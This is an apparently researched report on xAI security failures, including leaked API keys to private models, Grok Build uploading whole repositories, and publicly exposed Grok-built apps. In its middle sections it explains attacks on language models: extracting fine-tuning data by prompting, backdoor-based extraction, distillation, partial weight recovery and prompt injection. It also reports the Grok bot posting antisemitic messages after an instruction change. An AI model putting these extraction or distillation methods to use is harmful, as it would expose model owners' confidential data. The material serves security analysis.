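In July 2025, soon after xAI promised new checks, Grok's X bot posted antisemitic messages, some of them praising Hitler. xAI blamed an update to code that fed instructions to the bot. The update was live for about 16 hours and encouraged the bot to be blunt and unafraid of causing offence. xAI did not attribute the update to any individual or claim that anyone had skipped a review. Either the update also avoided the new checks, or the reviewers saw nothing wrong with it.

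xAI is the only source for its explanations, and a lone employee is a convenient culprit. The February line shielded the company's owner from criticism, and the May replies took up a subject on which Musk often posted. If somebody senior asked for either change, the case is much weaker evidence about what ordinary staff could do by themselves. The power to edit a prompt is also different from the power to query private models, and nobody has reported that the people behind the edits held unusually broad keys.

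### The trade-secret suit against a former engineer

On August 28, 2025, xAI sued former engineer Xuechen Li in federal court in California. Li had joined the company in early 2024 and worked on Grok. xAI alleges that on July 25 he copied confidential files from his company laptop to a personal system. According to the complaint, he had by then accepted a job at OpenAI and was selling about $7 million of xAI stock, and he resigned three days after the copying. xAI also alleges that he renamed and compressed files and deleted his browser history and system logs to hide the copying.

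The company described the material in broad terms, as technology that could save a competitor years of work and billions of dollars, so outsiders can't tell whether it included source code, model weights or only documents. According to xAI, Li admitted in writing at an August 14 meeting that he had taken files, and the company later found more on his devices that he hadn't mentioned.

xAI said its safeguards included a confidentiality agreement that Li had signed and security software that logged data leaving company laptops. By xAI's account, the software recorded the copying but did not block it. The company found the copying in a routine review of the logs on August 11, 17 days after it allegedly happened and two weeks after Li resigned.

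Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary order on September 2 barring Li from generative AI work at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed that its material had been deleted. Later that month, xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to obtain trade secrets. Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 because xAI had not alleged misconduct by OpenAI itself, but she allowed xAI to file an amended complaint. Her ruling did not settle the claims against Li, which had not yet gone to trial.

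The suit is poor evidence that xAI's staff had unusually broad access, even if everything the company alleges is true. An early Grok engineer would have needed a lot of confidential material to do his job, and most software companies would struggle to stop such a person from copying some of it. The public allegations don't establish that Li accessed files outside his own work. The case does show that xAI monitored staff laptops to some extent by mid-2025, but there is no sign that it watched public GitHub, where the two leaked keys appeared, as closely.

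### Grok Build's upload of whole repositories

The command-line version of Grok Build, a coding agent, can read and edit code, run commands and search the web, according to The Decoder's *xAI open-sources "Grok-Build" on GitHub after massive data breach*. On July 12, 2026, a researcher who publishes as cereblab reported that the tool was copying entire repositories to xAI.

cereblab's *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* describes intercepting the tool's traffic on one machine. The test put no real credentials at risk because it used a throwaway repository, with an invented API key and database password in a .env file. The repository also included a file containing a unique marker, and cereblab told the agent not to open that file.

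The traffic went out through two channels, one of which sent the model whatever Grok read. When Grok read the .env file, this channel sent the key and password unmasked. Some of this is unavoidable, since a model on xAI's servers has to receive the code it works on, but the tool could have masked obvious secrets first.

The other channel is much harder to justify. Grok Build bundled the repository's tracked files and full commit history and sent them to a Google Cloud storage area run by xAI. cereblab captured and unpacked the bundle and found the marker file that Grok was supposed to leave alone. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a test on a second, unrelated repository gave the same result.

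The volume of data is the clearest evidence that the uploads had little to do with answering questions. For a 12-gigabyte repository of files the model never read, Grok Build sent about 192 kilobytes to the model and 5.10 gibibytes to storage, roughly 27,800 times as much. The Hacker News' *Grok Build Uploaded Entire Git Repositories to xAI Storage* (2026) adds that the data went in 73 pieces and that xAI's server accepted every one.

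The full history would also have given xAI keys that programmers had deleted from the current code but never revoked. xAI was in effect collecting other people's credentials. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) noted that customers might need to replace their credentials even if xAI deleted its copies.

cereblab was careful about the limits of the tests, which established that xAI received and stored the data. They did not establish that xAI trained models on it, that staff read it, or that the tool always took files on the .gitignore list. One user's account went further. He ran the tool in his home directory and reported that it uploaded his SSH keys (credentials for logging in to other computers), his password manager's database, and his photos and documents, according to Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*. That is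 a single report, and cereblab's measurements don't cover it.

xAI had marketed the tool with the claim that "nothing from your codebase" went to its servers during a session, and several reports found that the privacy setting did not stop the uploads, according to The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud*. Soon after cereblab published, the uploads stopped without users installing anything, and a retest found that xAI had switched them off from its own servers.

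On Monday, July 13, xAI said that it never kept code from customers with zero-data-retention agreements, under which it promises to store nothing they send. Musk promised the same day to delete all user data uploaded before then. xAI added a privacy command and published the tool's source code, but Willison had seen no official explanation of why the tool made the uploads. No independent audit has confirmed the deletion. xAI has not said how many customers the uploads affected, how long it kept their data or whether anyone opened it.

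The repository uploads were an unsafe default, and probably not an accident in the usual sense. Someone at xAI built a separate upload channel, named the storage area grok-code-session-traces and wrote code to split large repositories into pieces. The name suggests that the company wanted records of coding sessions, perhaps for debugging, and taking whole repositories may have been more than anyone intended. Review also failed, because the tool shipped with a privacy claim that a test on one laptop could disprove. The case is not direct evidence about staff access, since nobody outside xAI knows which employees could open the storage area.

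### Apps that strangers could open

xAI gave the name Grok Build to a second product, a feature of the Grok chatbot that writes a working app from a description and publishes it at an address ending in grok.me. It began in July 2026 for subscribers on the most expensive plan. On August 19 xAI opened it to every plan, according to SpaceXAI's *Grok Build on web and mobile* (2026).

The security company Claroc published its study of these apps on November 10. It collected their addresses mainly from passive DNS records. Browsers use DNS, the internet's directory of addresses, to find sites by name, and some services record these lookups and let customers search them. Grok gives apps names made of four random words, which are hard to guess, but customers can find the names that appear in these records. Claroc then loaded each app's first page once, without signing in. *Researchers found 35,578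 Grok-built apps open to strangers. Some contained confidential data* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the full counts.

| Claroc's count | Number |
|---|---|
| Addresses found | 43,601 |
| Addresses tried | 43,551 |
| Apps still online | 37,571 |
| Apps that opened without sign-in | 35,578 (94.7%) |
| Apps that required sign-in | 1,993 |
| Open apps with private data, estimated from a sample | 650 to 800 |

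The 94.7% figure probably overstates how open Grok apps are in general. An app appears in the lookup records only after someone visits it, and private apps get fewer visits. Most of the open apps were harmless games, calculators and landing pages that their creators presumably wanted people to see. Claroc estimated that about one in ten held internal or sensitive material, and it rated the contents of about 2% as high or critical in severity.

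In that material, the researchers found a clinical briefing on one intensive care patient, a list of more than 3,500 hospital employees and a timesheet app with 18 passwords in its code. They identified 30 outside organisations whose internal data was exposed, six of them in the Fortune 500.

Staff at xAI and X had built 24 of the open apps. One held a confidential onboarding plan for a new sales hire, with the addresses of internal systems. Another was a sales map of 594 accounts. According to *Grok-Apps offen* (Januschewsky, 2026), there were also eight advertising proposals from X, and X had marked one of them, to a US federal agency, confidential. None of the reports mentions models, weights or keys among this commercial material.

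The most likely cause is the default setting on the publishing screen. In Claroc's paid account, Grok had already selected "Anyone with the link" from a list that also included "Invited users" and "Only you". The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026) reported that when the researchers shared a test app from ChatGPT, its default was "Only me". xAI's August announcement supports Claroc's finding, because its picture of the publishing screen shows access set to "Anyone with the link". The announcement lists "anyone with the link" and "the whole internet" as separate choices, but they give nearly the same access when an app's address is in a searchable database.

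Claroc also used Grok to build two apps with invented data. Grok made the first, a contact list, without any sign-in, so a stranger could add entries. The second was a customer list for a team of four, and it had a sign-in button. But Grok's code added each person to the team before checking whether they belonged to it, so an uninvited person with a Google account could read, edit and delete records. The researchers altered data only in their own apps, and the study doesn't show how many other people's apps had the same fault.

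xAI disputed the idea that apps became public by themselves. Apps stay private until their creator publishes them, the company said, publishing takes several deliberate steps, and employee accounts start with "Only you" selected. Claroc agreed that creators have to publish on purpose, but replied that extra clicks offer no protection if open access is already selected at the end of them. The company's earlier advertising doesn't help its case either. SpaceXAI's product page for the July test version promised that "one click publishes it to a live link" and suggested building internal tools that handle real work.

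xAI's claim about employee accounts does not explain why 24 staff apps were open. Januschewsky, an Austrian consultant and open critic of Musk, argues that either staff knowingly shared sales documents publicly or the default was not what xAI said it was. A less damning possibility is that staff used personal accounts, or that xAI introduced the safer default after they published the apps. Staff may also have chosen "Anyone with the link" to send an app to a colleague, without realising that strangers could find the address. In any of these cases, employees could still put confidential documents on the open web, and nobody at xAI noticed until an outsider did.

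The main problem was therefore an unsafe default, along with weak checks on what staff published. The incident is little evidence of broad access, because salespeople would normally have sales documents.

Claroc has a commercial interest in the story because it sells security services for apps built with AI. Its report ends by advertising them, as Cornelißen (2026) noted in *Grok Build*. Claroc also gave xAI little time to respond. It wrote to the address in the company's security.txt file on Sunday, November 8, reported another 22 staff apps on Monday, and published on Tuesday. By then xAI had not replied to the report, though it did answer a journalist. GitGuardian had looked for such an address in 2025 and not found one, but it got more of an answer than Claroc did.

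xAI took down all 24 staff apps but left other people's apps open, and Claroc began contacting the affected organisations itself. By November 12 there was no confirmation that xAI had changed the default, according to Radar Digital's *Grok* (2026). The company could have expected the problem. In August 2025 search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations, as Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot*, reported, after users pressed a share button that gave no warning that strangers could find the chats. And less than three weeks before Claroc's report, a researcher had shown that passive DNS records revealed some addresses of items shared through Muse, Meta's personal agent. The Muse team responded by disabling sharing altogether.

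## What the leaked keys could reach and what a holder could do with them

The two leaked keys are the best public evidence of how many people could query xAI's private models. They belonged to people in different jobs, and one opened at least 60 models and the other at least 52. This might suggest, but does not show, that xAI routinely gave all its technical staff the same access.

### From two keys to the rest of the staff

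It is fairly safe to conclude that the two holders had standing access, meaning access at all times without having to ask case by case. An API key provides this almost by definition, since the server answers each request without anyone approving it, and the first key kept working for about two months. It is harder to tell how many of their colleagues had the same access.

The two leaks are weak evidence of how many of xAI's technical staff had keys this broad. If half of them did, two staff members picked at random would both have broad keys one time in four. If only a tenth did, it would happen one time in a hundred. By the 5% cutoff common in statistics, two broad keys out of two rule out only shares below about 22%. Even that overstates the evidence, because the sample wasn't random. A leaked staff key that opened only the models on public sale would have drawn less interest on LinkedIn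 and probably no news story, so narrow keys could have leaked without attracting attention. Elez's key also may not have been a staff key at all.

According to xAI's documentation, whoever creates an API key must either list the models it can use or enter an asterisk, which gives it access to all of the team's models. Few people would list 60 models one at a time, so if the settings worked this way in 2025, both leaked keys probably had the asterisk and belonged to teams with access to dozens of models.

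Most jobs probably wouldn't require all the models the first key opened, because a development version of Grok, tweet-rejector and a SpaceX model look like three separate projects. An engineer who ran xAI's servers or tested every release might need them all, and Krebs's description of the first holder as technical staff is consistent with that. An engineer at DOGE seems much less likely to have needed dozens of private models, unless he was still working for xAI.

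Or xAI may have had one internal team with access to every internal model, and added staff to it as they joined the company. This would explain why two people in such different positions had keys of similar breadth. It would also explain how broad standing access came about, since anyone on the team could have created a similar key. That access would be defensible for a team of twenty researchers, but not for one that included the whole company and someone who had left for the government.

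A third possibility is that the keys gave access to fewer models than they listed, but the documentation makes this unlikely. xAI describes the list as the models "available to the authenticating API key", and an unofficial copy of SpaceXSI's API reference from the time of Grok 2 has the same wording. Listing everything a team can use takes a different request and a separate credential. Still, xAI may have applied its rules loosely to internal models, or left some on the list after switching them off. This could reduce the counts somewhat, but probably not to a handful.

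The keys' team numbers, permissions and model lists would settle most of this. In 2025 xAI's API had a request that returned information about the key itself. Docs.rs' *x-ai 0.1.0*, the code of an independent programmer's toolkit, lists the key's permissions, team and user among the fields. Matching team numbers on the two keys would point to a shared team, and an asterisk among the permissions would mean that nobody had chosen the models individually. Caturegli found the first key and reported what the second one opened, so he may have both model lists, though he hasn't published either. Comparing them would show whether the 52 models were mostly the same as the 60. Only xAI knows how many people were in the team and whether a salesperson's key would have opened the same models.

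A sizeable group of technical staff probably had broad standing access through a shared team, but two leaked keys are too little evidence to conclude that every employee had it by default.

### Recovering company data from a fine-tuned model

GitGuardian and Caturegli warned in 2025 that someone with the first key might have extracted company secrets from the private models by prompting them. Researchers have since measured how well this works, under conditions more favourable than a stranger with a leaked key would have had.

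Li and Wang (2025), in *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned an open model with 7 billion weights on a public collection of instructions, each paired with a response. They then sent the model 10,000 queries and compared its answers with the responses it had seen in training. None matched exactly. The average BLEU score, which measures overlapping wording on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.146, and about 80% of the answers scored below 0.2. But 152 answers, or about 1.5%, scored above 0.9, which makes them close to copies. Leaking that share of a collection could still do harm if it contained confidential engineering notes.

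The model had retained far more than these answers suggest. Language models write one token at a time, and each choice depends on the text before it. If the original response to a programming question began with code and the model began with "Here's", the rest of the answer differed too. To measure what the model could have produced without such slips, Li and Wang took 100 of the queries and gave the model the correct text up to each point. It then predicted the next token correctly 83% of the time. This figure overstates what the model had memorised, because a model that had never seen the responses would also predict many tokens of ordinary prose and code correctly.

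A thief can't correct the model's errors without already having the text. Li and Wang developed a method that partly overcomes this problem by comparing the fine-tuned model's answers with those of an ordinary model. It beat plain questioning by about 10% on average at reconstructing the data. The attacker must be able to see the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens and must already know at least some of the instructions or the responses. Getting the probabilities was not much of an obstacle, since only one of the 14 companies selling model access that Li and Wang checked had ruled out providing them. The need to know part of the data is a much bigger obstacle. A stranger who found the xAI key would have had no SpaceX documents to start from, although a former SpaceX engineer might have remembered enough to ask good questions.

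*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a way to recover fine-tuning data without knowing any of it beforehand, but the attacker must supply the original model and plant a hidden backdoor in it before the victim fine-tunes it on private data. Someone who found an xAI key on GitHub could not have done this, because xAI builds its own models.

These experiments mostly test whether an attacker can recover exact wording, which a thief may not care about. If xAI had trained grok-spacex-2024-11-04 on internal specifications, a question about a particular valve might have produced the right pressure limit in new wording. Li and Wang's exact-match test would count that answer as a failure, but a competitor would still value it. Models also invent plausible numbers, however, and a stranger would struggle to tell a real limit from an invented one. A rival company's engineers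 would do better because they could check an answer against what they already knew.

The warning was therefore reasonable, although a key holder could have extracted confidential data only if xAI had used it in training. Even then, patient questioning would more likely have produced facts and fragments than whole documents.

### Copying a model from its answers

A reader commenting on KrebsOnSecurity's May story wrote that well-funded criminals could distil the major models and remove their safeguards. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Krebs's sources didn't raise the possibility of copying the models.

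According to *DistillGuard* (2026), an attacker can reproduce a model's capabilities with a few thousand queries costing tens of dollars. This applies to fairly narrow skills and small student models, and the result is an approximation. The paper also tested defences that alter a model's answers to make them less useful for training, and found them generally insufficient.

Some developers also show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, but this offers less protection than it seems to. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that summaries of commercial models' reasoning could train small student models about as well as the full text, once the researchers had expanded the summaries and trained the students further by reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers). The students had at most 3 billion weights, and the researchers left out the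 companies' most capable models, partly for safety reasons.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) measures an attacker's resources by the number of requests they can make and the number of different prompts they have. A leaked key supplies requests, but to distill a model the holder also needs a large and varied set of prompts, a student model, and the computers and expertise to train it. A rival AI company has all of these, while an opportunist who finds a key on GitHub has none.

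Rival companies do distil Grok. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), a US government advisory, lists Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek distilled and Grok Code Fast-1 among those that Moonshot AI used. It describes access through developers' own APIs, cloud providers and resellers, and doesn't mention a leaked xAI key. The companies didn't need one, because xAI sold both models to the public. Using somebody else's key for a publicly sold model saves money and hides the user's identity.

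A leaked key is more useful to a distiller when it opens models that are not for sale. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes seven Chinese labs' distillation campaigns against Anthropic's Claude models. All of the campaigns targeted generally available models, and Anthropic had seen no attempts on Mythos 5, which the public can't use. Keeping a model private seems to be a good defence against distillation, and xAI lost that defence for dozens of models when the keys leaked. There is also a market for such keys. Anthropic says the resellers through which these labs reach Claude often use API credentials stolen from legitimate companies.

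### How much one key could have collected

The limits on the leaked accounts are unknown, so any estimate of volume is an illustration. If the first key allowed 60 requests a minute, a thief who ran it at that limit for the 59 days between GitGuardian's alert and its email to xAI would have sent about 5.1 million requests. At 1,000 tokens per request, including both question and answer, that would be about 5.1 billion tokens.

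Sixty requests a minute is 86,400 a day. Over 59 days that comes to about 5.1 million requests and 5.1 billion tokens.

In the unofficial copy of SpaceXSI's reference, the prices for Grok 2 work out to $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, the thief would have run up a bill of about $31,000 if half of the tokens were output. What xAI charged internally for its private models, if anything, is not publicly known.

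The estimate changes in proportion to its assumptions. With a limit of five requests a minute, the total falls to about 425,000 requests. The second key was public for at least a day, and the same 60 requests a minute would give 86,400 for each day it stayed live. A thief who wanted long coding sessions would also have sent requests much longer than 1,000 tokens. A cap on tokens per minute, which xAI also lets a key's creator set, would then have mattered more than a cap on requests.

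Anthropic has published how many exchanges (a request and its answer) it attributes to each company's campaign against Claude. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the figures from February 2026, and its September report gives the later ones.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not stated | Anthropic, February |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days, March and April 2026 | Anthropic, September |
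| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Not stated | Anthropic, February |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days, June and July 2026 | Anthropic, September |
| **One xAI key (illustration)** | **5.1 million** | **59 days** | **Assumed limits** |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days, July 2026 | Anthropic, September |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not stated | Anthropic, February |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 | Anthropic, September |
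| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 | Anthropic, September |

On these assumptions, someone with a single key could have collected as much as a modest industrial campaign. Two months of using the xAI key would still have produced fewer exchanges than two days of Alibaba's campaign at its peak of nearly 3 million a day.

The counts in the table come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the subject and uses distillation to argue for limits on chip exports to China. They also include exchanges that did not directly produce training data. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its roughly 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to clean up material it had already collected. But the number of exchanges probably wasn't the limiting factor, since Anthropic says its own research found substantial gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected.

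The campaigns were also less visible than use of a leaked key would have been. Alibaba spread its traffic over more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, and one reseller network managed more than 20,000 at once, to make the activity harder to spot. Requests on a leaked key would all have appeared under one xAI employee's name, day and night for two months, and anyone who looked at that account's usage would have noticed.

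### Why answers do not yield the weights

A thief who trained a student model on 5.1 million Grok answers would have a new model with none of Grok's weights. It might answer many questions as Grok does, but it could differ in size and design and would probably be weaker on subjects the prompts didn't cover.

An outsider can work out the weights of a very simple model by querying it. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. If it has 100 weights, 101 well-chosen queries give enough equations to solve for the weights and the constant, provided the answers are exact numbers. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces this kind of attack to Tramèr and colleagues, who in 2016 extracted linear models, decision trees and shallow neural networks through their APIs with a moderate number of queries.

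The weights of large language models are much harder to recover. These models have billions of weights arranged in many layers, and a user sees only the final text, which many different sets of weights could have produced. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues used specially designed queries to recover part of the weights of commercial language models, the closest anyone in that line of work has come to recovering a whole model. Part of the weights is not enough to run a model, so revoking the key would have ended a thief's use of Grok, but the thief could have kept using a student model already trained on its answers.

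### Altering a model or planting code

Carole Winqwist, GitGuardian's chief marketing officer, told KrebsOnSecurity that an attacker could use the leaked key for prompt injection, to "tweak" the model to serve their purposes, or to "try to implant code into the supply chain". These are different attacks, and each would require access that nobody has shown the key to provide.

To change a model for everyone who uses it, an attacker would have to change its weights or the instructions that xAI puts in front of it. Changing the weights would require a function that trains models, or permission to replace the files on xAI's servers. The copy of SpaceXSI's reference from the Grok 2 period lists functions for questioning models, listing them, counting tokens and looking up the key, but none for training. The current reference covers more services, but not training. xAI's staff must have had internal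 tools for fine-tuning, since they made fine-tuned models, but there is no evidence that an API key worked as a login to them. An asterisk covering all of the API's functions might also have opened some that xAI doesn't document, though nobody who examined either key has reported one.

As far as anyone knows, the leaked keys didn't give access to Grok's system prompt either. xAI said that the person who made the unauthorised change to the prompt in May 2025 had got round its code review, which means that prompts were handled as code. Someone with an API key can write a system prompt for their own conversation, but this doesn't affect other users.

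Prompt injection hides instructions in text, such as a web page or an email, that a model reads while working for someone else. A person with a leaked key already controls their own conversations, so they have no one else to attack there. To attack other Grok users, they would have to put the text where those users' Grok would read it, such as in a post on X, which doesn't require a key. Access to private models might have helped an attacker test hidden instructions on a new version of Grok before its release.

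A supply chain attack plants code in software that other people install or build on. This normally takes permission to change a code repository or control of an account that publishes software packages. The xAI key was a credential for a different service. The employee's GitHub account would have been far more useful for this, and there is no sign that anyone got into it.

The leaked keys probably wouldn't have let a thief keep access after xAI disabled them, either. Creating, changing or deleting keys through the API requires a management key, which xAI issues separately from ordinary API keys, so a thief with only an ordinary key would have had no obvious way to create another. This describes the current system, which may differ from the one xAI used in early 2025.

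Winqwist's more general remark, that access to the models could help with further attacks, is easier to defend. If tweet-rejector was a filter for posts on X, as its name suggests, a spammer with the key could have tested thousands of posts in private, without altering the model, and published only those that got through.

Criminals also use stolen keys to get a capable model for free. In its September report, Anthropic described hackers suspected of ties to the extortion group ShinyHunters, who had taken AI API keys from their victims' software suppliers. One of them used a stolen key for about three weeks to break into a French retail chain and probe another company's systems.

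## How often keys leak, how long they stay valid and how fast they are abused

GitGuardian's *AI Secrets Spread Fast* counted 6,273 xAI keys leaked on public GitHub in 2025, about 17 a day, so leaking a key was an ordinary mistake. Nearly all of the keys presumably belonged to customers, and the two that made the news were a tiny share. Judging whether the xAI cases were unusual in other ways, such as how long the keys worked or what they opened, requires figures from two kinds of research. Some researchers scan public code and websites for real keys and test whether they still work. Others publish decoy keys and measure how long strangers take to try them.

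### Counting leaked keys

In *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), GitGuardian reported 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. It scanned about 1.94 billion commits, nearly all the public ones on the site. About 1.28 million of the secrets, or 4.5%, were for AI services, up 81%. Half a percent of these AI secrets were xAI keys, while 113,000 were for DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

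GitGuardian's counts can include keys that don't work, because it counts strings with a distinctive format whether or not they open anything. For formats that cause more false alarms, it counts a string only if the first copy to appear was valid. A machine-learning filter then removes lookalikes such as dummy passwords.

GitGuardian had earlier counted 23.77 million secrets for 2024, a figure that *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes as a vendor's measurement, not a census. But the 34% rise to 28.65 million implies only about 21.4 million for 2024. GitGuardian improved its filter between the two counts and reran it on data back to 2021, which probably explains why the 2024 count fell by about a tenth.

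GitGuardian counted 6,273 leaked xAI keys in 2025 and says this was a rise of 555%, which would mean about 960 in 2024. The count deserves more trust than the percentage because GitGuardian's growth rates for single services are shaky. For keys to the search service Brave Search, it gives a rise of 1,255% in the report and 135% in the blog post.

GitHub's own figure is higher. Its secret scanning detected 39 million leaked secrets in 2024, according to Tech Monitor. GitHub also scans private repositories for paying customers, which may explain some of the gap. It published the number while announcing new security products, and GitGuardian and most other companies that publish such counts also sell scanning tools.

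Academic researchers with no product to sell found the same problem years earlier. *How Bad Can It Git*, a 2019 study by Meli and colleagues, monitored new public commits for nearly six months and searched a snapshot of 13% of GitHub's open-source repositories. It looked only for private key files and the keys of 11 major platforms, which have distinctive formats, but still found secrets in more than 100,000 repositories and thousands of new secrets every day. In a survey cited by *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), 30.3% of developers said they had come across a secret leak.

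Keys leak partly because they are stored on programmers' computers long before anyone uploads them. In late 2025, malware called Shai-Hulud 2 collected settings files and other secrets from thousands of machines. GitGuardian analysed the stolen data and found 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 machines, over half of which were automated build servers rather than personal computers. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. A programmer has to keep every copy out of Git, including those in .env files like the one that exposed the first xAI key.

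AI coding tools seem to have made leaks more common for a while. In 2025, commits that listed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a co-author leaked secrets about twice as often as public commits overall. Their leak rate peaked in August and had fallen to the human rate by December. Nobody has reported whether either of the xAI leakers was using such a tool.

Keys also leak through live websites, where scans of GitHub don't find them. For *Keys on Doormats* (2026), Demir, Vekaria and colleagues searched about 10 million sites as a browser would load them. The open-source scanner TruffleHog flagged about 2 million possible credentials for 14 services. The researchers tested these with harmless requests that only a valid credential could complete, and 1,748 worked. Most of the rest were identifiers that resembled GitHub tokens. OpenAI keys have a clearer format, and 181 of the 1,037 flagged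 worked. The researchers did not test for xAI keys.

Their test was stricter than that of the security company Intruder, which scanned about 5 million web applications in December 2025 and found some 42,000 exposed tokens, according to *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026). Only 1,748 of the 2 million candidates were working keys, so counts that don't include a validity test can greatly overstate how many exposed keys work.

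### Leaks at other AI companies

The closest comparison with xAI comes from the *Exposure Report* that the cloud security company Wiz published in November 2025. Wiz looked at the 50 private companies on Forbes's list of leading AI firms, excluded a few that had no presence on GitHub, and found a verified leak at 65% of the rest. "Verified" presumably means that the key worked when tested.

Wiz searched more thoroughly than most scanners do, reading full commit histories, logs, deleted forks and gists (short files that people share on GitHub). It also identified people who worked for each company or contributed to its code, and searched their personal repositories. The first xAI key was in an employee's repository, so a scan of the company's official account would have missed it.

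The 65% is the share of companies that had ever leaked a secret that a determined searcher could still find in 2025, not a yearly rate. A company with many staff and a long history on GitHub had more chances to leak one. But one company with no public repositories and only 14 GitHub members leaked a secret, while another with 60 public repositories had no leak that Wiz could find.

Wiz named only LangChain and ElevenLabs among the companies with leaks, so its results don't show whether xAI was one of them. The worst case it described was at a company that did not let Wiz name it. A deleted fork contained a token for Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and the token gave access to about 1,000 private models. Keys belonging to the company's employees also exposed training data for many of its private models.

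The Hugging Face token leak that Wiz found makes the reach of the xAI keys look less exceptional. It may even have been more serious, since a Hugging Face token often lets its holder download a model's files, including the weights, whereas an xAI key gives access only to its answers. But Wiz found one case on this scale among nearly 50 companies, while xAI leaked two keys that opened dozens of models within five months.

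Almost half of the reports Wiz sent to the companies never reached them or got no reply. By that standard, xAI's curt reply to GitGuardian after 12 hours was better than average.

### How long leaked keys keep working

Of the secrets leaked in 2022 that GitGuardian confirmed as valid that year, 64% still worked in January 2026. This is GitGuardian's most quoted statistic, but the heading in its report omits that the figure excludes secrets that were already dead in 2022 and the many it couldn't test. Nearly 70% of the same group had worked a year earlier, so owners were fixing very few by the fourth year.

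Other researchers have retested different keys and got results in the same range.

| Researchers | Keys tested | When retested | Share still working |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitGuardian | Secrets on public GitHub, confirmed valid in 2022 | January 2026 | Over 64% |
| Truffle Security | 10,616 Amazon cloud keys that surfaced between 2022 and 2026 | August 2026 | 88% |
| Truffle Security | About 22,000 live secrets on GitLab and Bitbucket, two rivals of GitHub | Six months after the scan | 80.9% |
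| Demir and colleagues | 1,175 live keys on websites, after emails to the sites' owners | 14 days and 172 days later | 74%, then 56% |

Truffle Security, which makes TruffleHog, tested leaked keys to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers and storage, for *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026). AWS has a request that identifies a key's account without changing anything, and a key is live if the request gets an answer. Truffle Security had found 64,024 live keys over the years but retested only the one-sixth of them for which it had complete credentials.

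The first xAI leak was short by these standards. By GitGuardian's dates, the key was public for 59 days, whereas the website keys that Demir and colleagues traced through old copies of the sites had been exposed for 12 months on average. But Demir and colleagues could trace only keys that still worked when they tested them, which left out keys that their owners had already revoked. The 12-month average therefore overstates how long a typical leaked key lasts, and the comparison favors xAI.

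A more important reason not to give xAI much credit is that many of the long-lived keys seem to belong to abandoned projects. The live Amazon keys had a median age of five years, among those whose creation date Truffle Security could read, and the median account behind them had spent three cents in the previous month. Only 817 of 9,308 active keys had a visible link to a business. xAI had much more reason to revoke a key to its unreleased models than a hobbyist has to revoke a forgotten key to an empty account.

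xAI was also in a stronger position than the owners in these samples, because it had issued the key itself. A customer who leaks an Amazon key has to find it, replace it wherever a program depends on it and then disable it. GitGuardian offers the fear of breaking something as one explanation of why so many organisations leave leaked keys alone. xAI could switch off an employee's key on its own servers, and the worst likely result was a broken script.

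xAI compares more favourably on how quickly it acted after a warning, as the key stopped working less than a day after GitGuardian's email. Demir and colleagues sent 9,746 emails about the keys they had found, more than half of which bounced. Within 14 days the owners had removed half of the keys from their pages but revoked only 26% of them. Separately, GitGuardian wrote to about 600 organisations about leaked cryptographic keys, and fewer than one in ten replied.

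Incomplete fixes like this are common. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live*, which covers the GitLab and Bitbucket secrets, found that 63.7% of developers had not tried to fix the leak. In a third of the repositories with live secrets, somebody had replaced the key in a new commit but left the old one in the history. In 2.3% of cases, the whole repository had been deleted or hidden. Marko Elez's leak belongs in that last group, since his repository disappeared within a day but his key kept working.

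### Decoy keys and the first use

Researchers measure how fast strangers use leaked keys by publishing a real key to an account with nothing valuable in it and recording each attempt to use it. *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* (2024) lists a series of such tests going back to 2020. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, disguised its decoy keys by copying a randomly chosen public repository and adding a file with the key in plain text.

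Two tests compared keys left on different websites. In 2024, Clutch Security spread Amazon keys over code-sharing sites, software libraries and forums, as Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) describes. For *Leaked and Still Live*, Truffle Security put one decoy key on each of three sites and counted the uses.

| Where the key was | Clutch Security: first use | Truffle Security: uses |
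|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Within minutes | 43 in the first hour |
| Docker Hub | Within minutes | Not tested |
| PyPI, Pastebin, Postman | Within several hours | Not tested |
| GitLab | 1 to 5 days | 2 in the first hour |
| Crates.io, public gists, JSFiddle, Stack Overflow, Reddit, Quora | 1 to 5 days | Not tested |
| Bitbucket | Not tested | None in 48 hours |
| npm, private gists | Never | Not tested |

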